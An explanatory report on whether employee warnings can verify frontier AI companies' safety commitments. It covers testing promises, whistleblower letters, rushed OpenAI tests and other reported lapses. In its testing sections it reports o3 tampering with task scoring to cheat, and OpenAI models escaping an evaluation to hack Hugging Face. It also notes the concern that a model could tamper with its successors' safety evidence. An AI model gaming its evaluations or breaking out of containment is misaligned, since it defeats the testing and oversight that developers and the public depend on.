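# Can employees' warnings verify the safety commitments of frontier AI companies?

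## What have AI companies promised, and what can outsiders check without an insider?

Frontier AI companies, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, build the most capable general AI models. They accept that these models could help people make biological weapons or carry out serious cyberattacks, or could act against their own developers. Since 2023 they have published promises about how they will guard against these risks. These promises, called safety commitments, cover testing, safeguards, in-house use of models and when to stop. Each company holds nearly all the evidence about whether it keeps its commitments. Employees see some of that evidence, and some current and former staff have argued that insiders who are free to speak could do the checking that outsiders cannot.

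### What the companies promise

A company usually gathers its commitments in a safety framework, a published document that sets out danger thresholds and what the company will do when a model reaches them. A threshold describes an ability. One in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), for example, is the ability to significantly help people with an undergraduate science degree make and use chemical or biological weapons. Companies have also made promises jointly. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 of them signed voluntary commitments. According to Computer Weekly's *AI firms can’t be trusted to voluntarily share risk information*, these included a pledge not to develop or deploy a system if they could not sufficiently reduce its risks.

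Most of what matters in the frameworks concerns testing before release, limits on internal deployment, or pause triggers.

The most familiar promise is to test models before release. OpenAI writes in its *Preparedness Framework*, whose current text dates from April 2025, that "We do not deploy models that reach a High capability threshold" until it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks. ("High" is a danger level below "Critical".) Keeping that promise requires testing the model first. The Safety Advisory Group, a panel of OpenAI leaders, reviews the results and recommends whether to go ahead, and top management decides. OpenAI has also promised to publish its findings "with each frontier model release".

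Internal deployment is a company's use of a model for its own work, often before the public has it. Anthropic warns that a model that an AI company's staff rely on heavily might be able to tamper with the training of its successors, or with the evidence about their safety. Its policy therefore includes a plan to "comprehensively gather, centralize, and maintain logs for all critical AI-development activities" and to have AI search the logs for suspicious behavior by both people and models. Anthropic promises to monitor internal use more than to restrict it. The same document includes restrictions among its recommendations for the whole industry, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" these recommendations on its own.

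A pause trigger is a condition, stated in advance, under which a company says it will stop training or deploying a model. OpenAI's framework implies one. If a model reaches the Critical level, the company requires adequate safeguards "during development, irrespective of deployment plans", so a team that lacks them ought to stop. OpenAI set out a much more specific rule in August 2026, after one of its unreleased models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a monitoring system that pages staff when it detects a likely violation of a critical security boundary. If they cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they "are expected to pause the activity".

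The wording of these commitments changes, which affects what outsiders can check. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) still contained a pledge "not to train or deploy models capable of causing catastrophic harm" without adequate safeguards. According to Williams and Freund's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pausing if it could not put the required protections in place in time. It rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one developer paused alone, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. It now says it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. That may be sensible, but without a commitment to pause, an employee who saw the company press ahead would have no violation of one to report.

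OpenAI has loosened its terms too. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing even a model with "critical risk" if a rival had already released a similar one. OpenAI announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). In late September, the company was still working on a framework for safety documentation during training, according to its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*. Anyone who accuses a company of breaking a promise therefore has to specify which version was in force on the day. The exact wording now also matters legally, because California's SB 53 allows fines for large developers that fail to follow their own frameworks (Kodama and Chen, 2026, *Frontier AI safety regulations*).

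### What shows from outside

Without an insider's help, outsiders can examine the released model, its system card (the company's published report on its tests of the model and their results) and any other evaluations that the company or independent testers publish. They can use these to check a few things. If a model comes out without a system card, anyone can see that day that the company has not published its findings. Independent researchers can also rerun a test on the released model and compare scores.

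Outsiders who get a matching score can confirm the score, but they still can't tell whether the company ran its test before or after the release, or whether it tested the finished model or an earlier version that later training changed.

| Promise | What outsiders can see | What stays inside |
|---|---|---|
| Testing before release | The model, its release date, the results in the system card | When the tests ran, on which version, how hard the testers tried, who approved the release and over whose objections |
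| Limits on internal deployment | Whatever the company later chooses to publish | Which models staff use, since when, for what work, and what the logs contain |
| Pause triggers | An announcement that the company has paused | Whether the condition arose, whether work actually stopped, when it resumed |

Outsiders know some things about the right-hand column because companies told them. The Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that rates AI companies on safety, asked firms whether outside testers had finished before or after broad internal deployment. One company replied that its outside tests for scheming, cyber-offense and situational awareness came before, and another that its outside tests were complete only afterwards. Companies don't have to disclose this timing in their system cards, and the survey answers are self-reported.

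The update log of Anthropic's policy lists where the company fell short during the policy's first year, shortfalls it made public in October 2024 (Anthropic, 2026). It had finished one round of evaluations three days after the three-month deadline. Some evaluations had also lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability, such as letting it reason step by step or taking the best of several attempts. Leaving these out can make a model look weaker, and so safer, than it is. Anthropic judged the risk minimal and then lengthened the interval to six months. An outsider could hardly have discovered the late finish from the published scores. An internal report had already recorded the missing techniques.

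In its August 2026 statement, OpenAI conceded that its monitoring had not covered every training run in which models used tools. It also reported that its largest planned run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) was on hold. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* describes how a model built for long tasks failed in new ways during limited internal use, which led the company to suspend access for a time. Outsiders learned of the internal use, the failures and the suspension of access from that same announcement. They have no practical way to tell whether the reinforcement learning run stayed on hold.

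Many commitments would be hard to check even if companies were open about dates, because they take effect only once a model crosses a threshold, and the company decides whether it has. When Anthropic concluded in February 2026 that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, it added that ruling this out was "becoming increasingly difficult" and required assessments "more subjective than we would like". An employee might disagree with such a judgment, perhaps with good reason, but be unable to point to a moment when someone broke a promise.

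The lack of outside checks also gives companies less reason to be careful. Miles Brundage, a senior policy researcher who left OpenAI in October 2024, wrote at the time that "difficulties around credible commitments to and verification of safety levels" encourage companies to cut corners (Fortune, 2024). A careful company spends time and money on tests but gets little credit for them if nobody can distinguish it from a careless one.

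### The right to warn

On June 4, 2024, less than two weeks after the Seoul summit, thirteen current and former AI company employees published an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. According to TIME, eleven were current or former employees of OpenAI and the other two came from Google DeepMind. Six signed anonymously, including every signatory who still worked at OpenAI. Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell, three of the field's best-known researchers, endorsed the letter.

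The signatories start from an imbalance of knowledge. The companies know what their systems can do, how well their protective measures work and how large the various risks are. They have weak duties to share some of this with governments and no duty to share any of it with the public, and the signatories do not trust all of them to volunteer it. As long as no government oversees the companies effectively, they write, those who work there or used to are "among the few people who can hold them accountable". Confidentiality agreements, however, leave staff free to complain only to the company itself, and ordinary whistleblower law mostly covers illegal acts, when much of what worries them was not illegal. They asked the companies to accept four principles:

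1. No agreements that forbid criticism of the company over risks, and no financial punishment for such criticism.
2. An anonymous channel through which staff can take concerns to the board, to regulators and to a qualified independent organization.
3. A culture in which staff can raise such concerns openly, including in public, provided they protect trade secrets.
4. No retaliation against staff who make confidential information about risks public after other routes have failed.

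The fourth drew most of the criticism. The signatories had qualified it by saying that staff should use the anonymous channel first once a working one exists, and should never reveal more than necessary. Joshua Achiam, a researcher at OpenAI, still thought it would let safety staff disclose whatever they judged fit, and warned that leaked secrets could themselves be dangerous. He also argued that product teams would stop inviting safety staff to sensitive meetings if they expected those staff to go public afterwards. Amanda Askell of Anthropic replied that, in her experience, colleagues included her in launch discussions knowing that she might delay the launch. The exchange settles little because each was describing one workplace, but if Achiam is right about even some companies, employees with a right to speak could lose the access that makes their testimony useful for verification.

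OpenAI responded that staff already had an anonymous hotline and a safety committee that included board members, Computer Weekly reported. This does not address the signatories' complaint that the channels open to them were all internal.

Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher who signed the letter, linked its demands to the companies' promises in a public post that same week. He argued that voluntary public commitments are the main assurance AI companies offer, yet the public has no good way to tell whether a company keeps them, and the company has no incentive to show it. He gave the example of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which he thought was well drafted. But the teams applying it work under commercial pressure, he said, and might have little recourse if managers gave them too little time. An employee who discovered a breach could report it only to the company responsible. Hilton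 concluded that the public needs confidence that companies will not retaliate against staff who speak out if those companies are to be "held accountable to their own commitments".

Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* has since made a stronger claim than Hilton's, calling whistleblowing "likely the only way" for the public and regulators to find out whether companies apply their voluntary standards. That goes too far, since Anthropic and OpenAI have both reported lapses of their own, although a company that reports on itself chooses which lapses to disclose, when, and how to describe them. Outside evaluators working within a company might also be able to check. Hilton's claim is harder to dispute, but freedom to speak is only a necessary condition for verifying a promise. Some employee must also see the breach, recognize it, decide to report it, and persuade outsiders that the report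 is true.

### Warnings and evidence

People use the word "whistleblower" for someone who says that AI is dangerous and for someone who says that a company skipped a test it had promised to run. The letter itself belongs with the former. The signatories mention human extinction among the risks and describe a general failure of accountability, but they cite no particular test or missed deadline. One of them, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, explained that he had not signed because of anything he wanted to warn about at his current or former employers. On the day the letter appeared, the technology newsletter Platformer put the obvious question in the headline of its commentary, *What aren’t the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?*

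A general warning cannot show whether a company kept a commitment, because the same employee could give the same warning about a company that had kept all its commitments. The warning can still be right and important. It shows that well-informed people are worried, and it may help outsiders decide where to look.

A report can show that a company broke a specific promise if it identifies the commitment, an act that contradicts it and preferably a date, as in Anthropic's account of its own three late days. How easily anyone can produce such a report depends on how the company worded the promise. A witness can measure whether a company met a standard like "within 30 minutes", but whether it met one like "sufficiently minimized" is mostly a matter of argument.

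Confidentiality restricts these reports the most. Achiam described an unwritten rule that the leading companies tolerate public worry about AI as long as employees don't share confidential information. Beth Barnes, a former OpenAI researcher who founded the evaluation organization METR, said that nondisclosure agreements would forbid any criticism based on what a person had seen inside. Employees can therefore say fairly freely that AI is dangerous, but such warnings don't verify whether a company has kept its commitments, and employees take a real risk if they say that a test never happened.

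Employees can also verify a promise by confirming that the company kept it, but this takes more knowledge than refuting it. An engineer who saw one model released untested can refute the claim that a company tests every model before release. To confirm that claim, someone has to know about every model and know that the tests covered the version that shipped. Nanda's remark that he had nothing to warn about falls well short of that, and he did not offer it as a confirmation. A company can ask employees to vouch for it in public, but outsiders would expect a company hiding a broken promise to do the same.

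## What have employees revealed about shortened safety testing?

Employees and outside testers have twice given reporters detailed accounts of rushed safety tests, both times about OpenAI. The 2024 accounts concerned GPT-4o, a general model launched that May, and the 2025 accounts concerned o3, a model that works through a problem at length before answering. Former staff also complained in 2025 that OpenAI had not tested specially trained versions of its newest models, though it had said it would, and that it ran tests on earlier versions than the ones it released. Much of what these people described has held up, but only the alleged failure to test specially trained versions clearly conflicts with something OpenAI had put in writing, and the proof of that is incomplete.

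### GPT-4o, May 2024

In July 2023 OpenAI promised the White House that it would test new models for dangers such as help with bioweapons or cyberattacks. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), the first version of its safety framework, gave the details that December. The company would test models "before, during, and after training", and again whenever a model's effective computing power had more than doubled. It would score each model in four risk categories, report to the Safety Advisory Group, and release only models that scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. OpenAI did not say how long any of these steps should take.

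In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that some members of OpenAI's safety team had felt pressure to speed through the model's safety tests to meet a launch date set by the company's leaders. The Post cited three anonymous people familiar with the matter. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before testing began, and one of the three said, "We basically failed at the process." The Post did not give the sources' jobs, though "we" suggests that this one was an employee. Anyone on the staff could have seen the invitation, but far fewer people would have known how long the tests took.

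A representative of the preparedness team, which runs the tests, confirmed to the Post that the evaluations took place in a single week. He thought a week was enough to complete them, but he called the timing "squeezed" and said the team was rethinking its whole approach. He said that in April, seeing that time would be short, he had agreed on a fallback plan with company leaders, including Mira Murati, then chief technology officer. If the results looked worrying, OpenAI would release an older version of the model, on which the team had finished its tests. He said the team also held dry runs in the weeks before the launch, scheduled human evaluators in several cities at a cost of hundreds of thousands of dollars, and warned the Safety Advisory Group that it would have little time to analyze the results.

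OpenAI spokesperson Lindsey Held said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process" but conceded that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

The critics and the company agreed that the testing took a week and was stressful. The party is less damning than it sounds because, under the fallback plan, OpenAI could have kept the date and launched a different model. The employees who complained had expected the model to pass, and the tests apparently raised no alarm, so nobody can know whether the leaders would have switched models.

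The Post also quoted two former employees, though neither described that week. Jan Leike, who had co-led a team working on long-term risks, resigned days after the launch and wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". William Saunders, a research engineer who had left in February, months before the launch, spoke of "rushed and not very solid" safety work done to meet a shipping date. Their remarks make a pattern of putting products ahead of safety more believable.

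OpenAI published more evidence in its *GPT-4o System Card* (2024), dated August 8, about three months after the launch. More than 100 outside red teamers, people a company asks to provoke bad behavior from a model, had worked on GPT-4o from early March to late June. They concentrated on its ability to hold spoken conversations, which fits Held's statement that OpenAI had held back some multimedia features to continue its safety work. The tests squeezed into a week were those for catastrophic risk, most of which covered text and images. Other testing took months and continued after the launch.

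Later retellings omit that distinction. The plaintiff in Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI "compressed months of safety testing into a single week". Florida makes a similar claim in its suit, contrasting the week with "the months of testing required", according to Fox Business' *5 most explosive claims from Florida's lawsuit against OpenAI, Sam Altman*. OpenAI's framework did not require months of testing. Both suits also allege that the chief executive, Sam Altman, personally overruled safety staff. That would be important if a court established it, but the Post had not reported it. Lines's lawyers also quote the remark about the party, which readers might mistake for the account of a second witness. It comes from the same anonymous person, quoted again two years later.

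Held said that after the launch, the company committed to allocating more time to the process in future. The commitment did not specify how much time.

### o3, April 2025

Nine months later, eight people familiar with OpenAI's testing told the Financial Times that the tests had become less thorough (article reproduced in Goldbach, 2025, *Need Longer AI Testing Time*). OpenAI was now giving staff and outside groups just days to test its models, and some testers of o3 had less than a week. Testers of GPT-4, released in 2023, had six months. One of them said that some dangerous capabilities were found only two months into testing.

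The Financial Times did not say how many of the eight were employees. One was testing o3 at the time and called the rush "reckless", and others knew about earlier tests or what the tests cost. Testers know firsthand their deadlines and how much they leave undone. They know much less about other teams' work, and outside testers may see only part of the company's own results. The accounts are therefore strong evidence that some people had very little time, but weaker evidence that OpenAI's testing as a whole was not thorough.

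OpenAI replied that it had become more efficient, partly by automating tests, and that it tested its models thoroughly, especially for catastrophic risks. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had struck a good balance between speed and thoroughness.

The strength of this reply depends on what testers need the time for. They need some of it to draw out a model's full ability, and rushing can make a model look safer than it is, just as the missing techniques could in Anthropic's early evaluations. OpenAI itself regards any one-time result as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what a model may do in the world. Automation solves part of this problem. Once a team has written a set of tasks and a program to mark the answers, it can test each new model quickly without losing anything. But the program covers only dangers that someone has already thought to test for.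 GPT-4's testers may have taken two months to find some capabilities because they were still inventing their methods, in which case a team today might find them in a day. But if the delay arose because nobody had thought to look, a team with one week could miss the next surprise of that kind. The source did not name the capabilities, so outsiders can't tell which explanation is correct.

METR, an evaluation organization, soon publicly supported part of the story. It tested earlier versions of o3 and the smaller o4-mini over 15 days, according to OpenAI's *OpenAI o3 and o4-mini System Card*. Architecture & Governance's *Safety Versus Profits* reports that METR described the period as "only three weeks", which may be the same length of time if the system card counted working days. METR used only simple scaffolds, the software that lets a model act in steps, and expected higher scores with more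 effort, according to Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. In February, METR had received an earlier version of another model, GPT-4.5, one week before the model's release.

METR had more time with o3 than the testers given the least time in the Financial Times article, so its account supports their general complaint but does not confirm the details. o3 was also not a routine update for which a quick check would obviously be enough. METR found that the model's abilities exceeded projections based on earlier trends, and that it tried to cheat in roughly 1% of all task attempts. In one exercise that asked it to speed up a piece of code, it successfully tampered with the scoring in 5 of 24 experiments.

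The reporting does not seem to have given the testers more time. The Financial Times had said that o3 might come out as early as the following week, and OpenAI dated the system card April 16, 2025. The day before, the company had replaced its safety framework, and the new version made part of what the eight people had described as a decline into written policy. Every model it covers goes through automated tests before deployment, while slower "deep dives", such as work with human experts or laboratory studies, follow if the Safety Advisory Group asks for them. OpenAI explained that it was releasing better models more often and needed tests that could keep up.

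### Tests on fine-tuned versions

Steven Adler's complaint concerned tests of fine-tuned models, regardless of how long the tests take. Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small, specialized set of data. For example, to find out how much a model could help someone make a virus more transmissible, a company can fine-tune it on specialized virology material and then test it. The extra training can strengthen a skill that the ordinary model shows only weakly, and it can make the model less likely to refuse. The score then approximates what a determined attacker could get from the model, whereas a test of the ordinary version shows roughly what a casual user could get.

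In its 2023 framework, OpenAI promised to run its evaluations on base models and also on "fine-tuned versions designed for the particular misuse vector", without safeguards. Adler thought the idea "truly laudable", and in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* he noted that no other company had committed to as much. But he doubted that OpenAI was doing it. The Financial Times reported that the company had done such tests only in a limited way, on an older and less capable model, and had never published fine-tuned scores for newer models such as o1 and o3-mini. The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* noted that the only fine-tuned result in o3-mini's safety report came from GPT-4o.

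Adler had led OpenAI's dangerous-capability testing, as he wrote under the name sjadler (2025) in *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, so he knew what to look for. But he based his accusation on a review of published reports, and put it cautiously, writing that it was "not clear" that the company was following through. An outsider could have made the same argument by comparing the framework with the system cards. Daniel Kokotajlo, another former OpenAI researcher, added a recollection from inside the company when he commented on Adler's post. He wrote that in 2022 he had told colleagues the whole testing program would be "worse than useless" unless fine-tuning eventually became an important part of it, and that everyone had agreed they would get there.

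In response, OpenAI told the Financial Times that there was no agreed recipe for approaches such as fine-tuning, and that it was confident in its methods and had described them openly. That may justify choosing one fine-tuning method over another, but it doesn't show whether the company made misuse versions of o1 and o3-mini at all, as the framework then in force required. If it didn't, it broke a written commitment. OpenAI had promised to run these tests and might have run some without publishing them. A member of the preparedness team could say whether it did.

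The question no longer applied to o3 by the day of its release. OpenAI's framework of April 15 mentions fine-tuning as an example of what the company might do "if the weights will be released", that is, if anyone will be able to download the model. Otherwise, OpenAI relies on a version of the model that rarely refuses, plus the best available tools. OpenAI's change log described the new section as giving "more detail on our capability elicitation approach". Fortune reported that Adler described the change as OpenAI "quietly reducing its safety commitments", though he told readers that he was happy overall to see the framework updated.

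One argument for the narrower rule is that if outsiders can't retrain a model, tests with prompts and tools come closer to what they can do with it. The rule works less well if thieves take the weights, or if better prompting later brings out capabilities that fine-tuning would have revealed at the start. OpenAI did follow the rule for gpt-oss-120b, which anyone can download. The company fine-tuned the model adversarially before releasing it, and METR (2025) reviewed the method and made 17 recommendations. METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave OpenAI approval over the published review.

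### Tests on earlier versions

The Financial Times reported that OpenAI ran safety tests on checkpoints, which are snapshots of a model saved during training, and then kept improving the model before releasing it. A former member of OpenAI's technical staff said it was "bad practice to release a model which is different from the one you evaluated". OpenAI said the checkpoints were "basically identical" to what it launched.

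The complaint matters because training after a test can change the behavior that the test measured. By OpenAI's own figures, an early version of GPT-4o correctly refused to identify a speaker from a recording 83% of the time, and the deployed version did so 98% of the time. On requests to infer personal traits from a voice, accuracy rose from 60% to 84%. OpenAI intended these improvements, and they span a longer stretch of training than the last days before a launch. Still, they show that two versions under the same name can behave quite differently, and nobody outside the company can check the phrase "basically identical" without access to both.

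The practice was not new in 2025. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) says that outside experts tested early versions of the model and precursors of the one OpenAI launched. Some of this is unavoidable, because experts who start months before launch must work with an unfinished model, and early testing leaves time to fix the problems they find. In its 2023 framework, OpenAI explicitly promised to test checkpoints during training, but it also promised tests after training, so testing only a checkpoint would break that commitment. For o3, OpenAI wrote that outside assessors as a group had received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates, although METR's own results came from earlier checkpoints.

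### Less testing and broken promises

A short test breaks a promise if the company had promised a longer one, or if rushing made it skip a step it had promised to take. OpenAI's frameworks set no minimum length, so a short test can break their promises only if a promised step was skipped. Complaints about how few days testing took are therefore most useful as a reason for outsiders to ask what was left out. For GPT-4o, the people who complained to the Post did not identify any promised test that the team had skipped, and the representative said the team had completed them all. For the models before o3, the omitted step could plausibly be testing fine-tuned versions.

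| Allegation about OpenAI | What the company had promised | Does it contradict the promise? |
|---|---|---|
| It tested GPT-4o for catastrophic risks in one week | Tests before, during and after training, of no stated length | No. It shows hurry, which the company admitted |
| It planned the GPT-4o party before it had results | To release nothing that scored above "medium" | No, unless it would have ignored a bad result |
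| It gave some o3 testers less than a week | After GPT-4o, more time in future, with no number | Possibly, if its own team also had no more than a week |
| It did not fine-tune o1 and o3-mini for misuse tests | Tests on fine-tuned versions | Yes, unless it ran tests that it never published |
| It tested checkpoints and released later versions | Tests during and after training | Only if it left the final version untested |

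The third row is the closest anyone has come to showing that OpenAI broke its word on testing time. In 2024 its spokesperson, Held, said it would allow more time, and in 2025 people inside and around the company described deadlines of days. But Held was talking about the preparedness team's process. The Financial Times did not report how long that team had with o3, and if it had ten days, OpenAI kept its word.

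A company can keep every written promise and still miss a danger because it tested too briefly. An employee who reports this gives the public evidence it needs about how well the company tests, which may be more important than a report of a missed deadline. OpenAI has since written its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet the baseline requirements of several laws, including California's, so anyone making such a complaint today would have another document to check it against.

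### Reports from 2026

The public learned of the clearest testing failure of 2026 from OpenAI, the company responsible. In August it published a technical report on how its models had broken into Hugging Face during an internal evaluation. OpenAI wrote that, with hindsight, some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The models had turned a software storage tool into an improvised message board, and later used an unknown flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI delayed the release of one model while it re-examined its safety practices. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their models had also hacked real systems during pre-release testing.

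These incidents complicate the complaint about short tests, because a capable model can do damage while the company is still testing it. People in Washington and the press had mostly treated testing as a way to protect the public from a finished model, so they thought more testing before release was better. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) had argued for less emphasis on extra testing just before release and more on earlier testing and better forecasting. By that standard, an employee who reports that the final round took only a week is describing the less important part of the schedule. It would be more useful to know what the company had tested before its staff, or other models, began to use the new one.

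The 2026 insider story that is most like the earlier two is about the safety testers. In August, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its Preparedness team at the end of July, weeks after the Hugging Face attack, and split the work among other teams. The Next Web's *OpenAI split up the team that assessed catastrophic model risks* (2026) noted in an update that OpenAI denied this and said the team still existed. That denial gives outsiders less to rely on than the company's 2024 response, which confirmed the awkward fact and disputed only its meaning.

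Even if the report was right, the reorganization alone would not necessarily have broken a promise. OpenAI's 2023 framework specifically assigned the Preparedness team to run evaluations and send monthly reports to the Safety Advisory Group, the leadership and the board. The April 2025 framework requires tests and a report before each covered deployment, under the Safety Advisory Group's oversight, but other teams could in principle do that work. To show a breach, someone would have to say that OpenAI deployed a particular model without the tests or without the report, and the people most likely to know are the members of the team that OpenAI had allegedly just split up.

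## Which other broken commitments came to light, and who revealed them?

In 2024, people from inside OpenAI also said that the company had withheld computing power it had publicly promised to a safety team, and that its partner Microsoft had tested a new model on users in India without approval from the two companies' joint safety board. Outsiders have found more cases since. In 2025, journalists noticed that Google had released a model without a safety report, and in 2026 a watchdog group accused OpenAI of ignoring its own framework. That summer, Hugging Face and a group of independent researchers each discovered actions that OpenAI's models had taken outside the company's systems.

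The insiders described decisions that left almost no public trace, such as how executives divided up computer chips and whether a committee had approved a test. Outsiders noticed that a document was missing, that a company's conduct appeared to conflict with its rules, and that models had left evidence of their activity on other people's computers. In most of these cases, some people at the company apparently knew before the public did.

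### The pledge of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up its Superalignment team to work out how people could control AI systems smarter than themselves. It promised the effort "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". Compute is processing power, and safety researchers need a lot of it to run experiments on large models. Few safety commitments contain a number, so this one looked unusually easy to check.

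On May 21, 2024, Kahn (2024) reported in *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* that the company had not kept this promise. Half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told him that the team never received close to a fifth, and that its computing power came from the ordinary compute budget, which the company reassesses every quarter. Researchers could ask for extra capacity between budget meetings, but executives routinely turned this team down. The sources said that Bob McGrew, the vice president of research, passed on the refusals, and that Murati, the chief technology officer, and others took part in the decisions.

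Jan Leike, who had led the team with OpenAI's cofounder Ilya Sutskever, had written publicly four days earlier, after resigning, that the team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". He was about as well placed to know as anyone, and he used his own name, but the remarks that Kahn quoted did not mention the 20%. The anonymous sources linked the shortage to that promise. Five of them said it had worsened after November 2023, when the board, with Sutskever's vote, briefly removed Sam Altman as chief executive. One disagreed, saying the team had been short of compute from the beginning. This disagreement makes the rest of their account slightly more believable, because people who had coordinated their story would probably have agreed on when the shortage started.

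The promise is hard to check because, according to one source, nobody told the team how to calculate the 20%. It could have meant 20% in each of the four years, or 5% a year, or 1% or 2% for three years and the rest in the fourth. At 5% a year, OpenAI would have owed the team only about 4% by May 2024, so it could have been on schedule even if the team had never received close to 20%. Kahn did not report what share the team received. If OpenAI had planned to deliver most of the compute in the last year, nobody could have proved a breach before 2027.

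Two facts count against these generous readings. If OpenAI had intended to catch up later, it might still have refused extra requests while chips were scarce, but it would have had an obvious reason to tell the team about the plan, and by this account it never did. And in the week before the article appeared, OpenAI disbanded the team and reassigned its remaining members, about 25 people. Because the company had made its pledge to the research effort, it could still have spent the compute on similar work elsewhere, but nobody outside the company could tell whether it did.

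OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's requests for comment, but Altman and Greg Brockman, the company's president, answered Leike on social media. They thanked him, said the company had to keep improving its safety work to match each new model, and described a future approach that relied more on testing models under development. Their statement, as Kahn reported it, did not address the 20%.

This information took about ten months to reach the public, although the team must have known about the refusals as they happened. Kahn's sources feared losing their jobs or their shares, and they spoke only as the team was breaking up. By then it was too late to help the team get its chips, but they could still help outsiders judge how far to trust the next promise of this kind. Outsiders could not have worked that out alone, since even a thorough reader of OpenAI's research papers would have seen only that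 the team was publishing some work, such as its December 2023 experiments in using a weaker model to control a stronger one.

### The test in India

The story about India concerns a safety review process that Microsoft and OpenAI ran through their joint Deployment Safety Board. Microsoft described the process in a statement for the UK's 2023 AI Safety Summit. The companies had agreed on levels of ability that would trigger a review of a model before its "first release or downstream deployment". The board then reviewed their teams' records of how they had looked for, measured and dealt with risks. Microsoft said that the board's processes dated from 2021 and that the board had reviewed several models, including GPT-4.

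Kokotajlo, who worked on governance at OpenAI until April 2024, said that June in a New York Times article republished by the NZ Herald that Microsoft had quietly begun testing a new version of Bing in India in 2022. He said some OpenAI employees believed it contained GPT-4, which was then unreleased, and that he was told Microsoft had not obtained the board's approval. The board later learned of the tests from reports that Bing was behaving strangely toward users and, by his account, did nothing to stop Microsoft from releasing the product more widely.

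This evidence is much weaker than what the sources gave about compute. Kokotajlo was repeating what someone had told him about the approval and what colleagues believed about the model. He did not claim to have sat on the board or seen its records. A board member could have said whether a request for approval ever arrived, and an engineer at Microsoft could have said which model was running.

Microsoft disputed the claims in the same article. Its spokesperson, Frank Shaw, said that the Indian tests had not used GPT-4 or any other OpenAI model. If so, the board had nothing to approve. Shaw also said that Microsoft first released technology based on GPT-4 in early 2023, after a predecessor of the safety board had reviewed and approved it. If the tests did use GPT-4, that approval came too late to cover them. Microsoft also made a general statement that the board had reviewed GPT-4, but it did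 not say when, so the statement doesn't show that the review came before the tests.

Shaw's denial dates from June 2024. Windows Central summarized another report that Microsoft had tested unreleased GPT-4 in India, and that Altman had known and had not passed the information on. OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. The two reports agree on the model, but they may come from the same people at OpenAI and so may not be fully independent.

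Outsiders had seen signs of the problem long before. In February 2023, New York Times columnist Kevin Roose published a conversation in which the new Bing chatbot said its name was Sydney and it was in love with him. Fortune (2023) then reported that users in India seemed to have encountered the same behavior months earlier. One Microsoft manager had tweeted that Sydney had run in several markets for a year "with no one complaining", and later admitted that his team had missed some cases, according to Semafor. A spokesperson told Semafor that Microsoft had been testing a chat feature "based on earlier models" in India since late 2020. That is consistent with Shaw's denial, but it is little evidence of which model Indian users were talking to two years later.

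So outsiders showed within days that Microsoft was wrong about the complaints. They could not see the review, so they had no reason to suspect that the test might have skipped it. That allegation had to come from an insider, and it took at least 17 months to reach the public.

It is also uncertain whether anyone broke a public promise. Microsoft described the board's rule publicly in 2023, after the test, and in 2022 the rule may have been only an arrangement between the two companies. But if a company lets a partner ignore its internal rules, outsiders have good reason to doubt that it enforces its published ones.

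In May 2026 Murati, a much more senior insider who had by then left OpenAI, testified by video in Elon Musk's lawsuit against Altman and the company. *Under Threat of Perjury* (Dupré, 2026) reported that Murati said Altman had incorrectly told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to bypass an internal safety board. A lawyer asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, and she answered "no". Her testimony is firmer evidence than Kokotajlo's because she was speaking under oath about her own conversation, but it doesn't establish that the model was released without a review.

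Musk's lawyer Steven Molo went further, contending that Altman had released GPT-4 Turbo with no safety review and had falsely told others that none was necessary, according to Piedmont Exedra. He may have been referring to the same episode as Murati. But this was a lawyer's contention, not testimony, and the expert witness he put it to was only giving an opinion on how a board should react if it were true. If Murati was talking about GPT-4 Turbo, which OpenAI launched in November 2023, the public heard from her two and a half years later, and only because Musk sued.

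### The missing model card

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025, saying that it led common benchmarks "by meaningful margins", but did not publish a model card, Google's name for a system card. The newsletter Transformer soon noticed the omission. It pointed out that the word "safety" did not appear in Google's announcement, and accused the company of breaking its promises to the US government.

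Google had made several such promises, which Nolan and Kahn (2025) traced back to July 2023 in *Google's latest AI model is missing a key safety report*. That month, Google and other companies told the White House that they would publish reports on all major public releases more powerful than the existing state of the art, covering safety evaluations, important limitations and red-teaming results. In October 2023 Google accepted a G7 code of conduct that also called for public reporting. In Seoul in May 2024 it promised to be open about how it assessed risks and to explain what role, if any, governments and other outsiders played.

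On April 2 a spokesperson told Fortune that Google had tested the model before releasing it and that the documents were "forthcoming". A week later Google had still not published them. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025) is dated April 16, about three weeks after the release.

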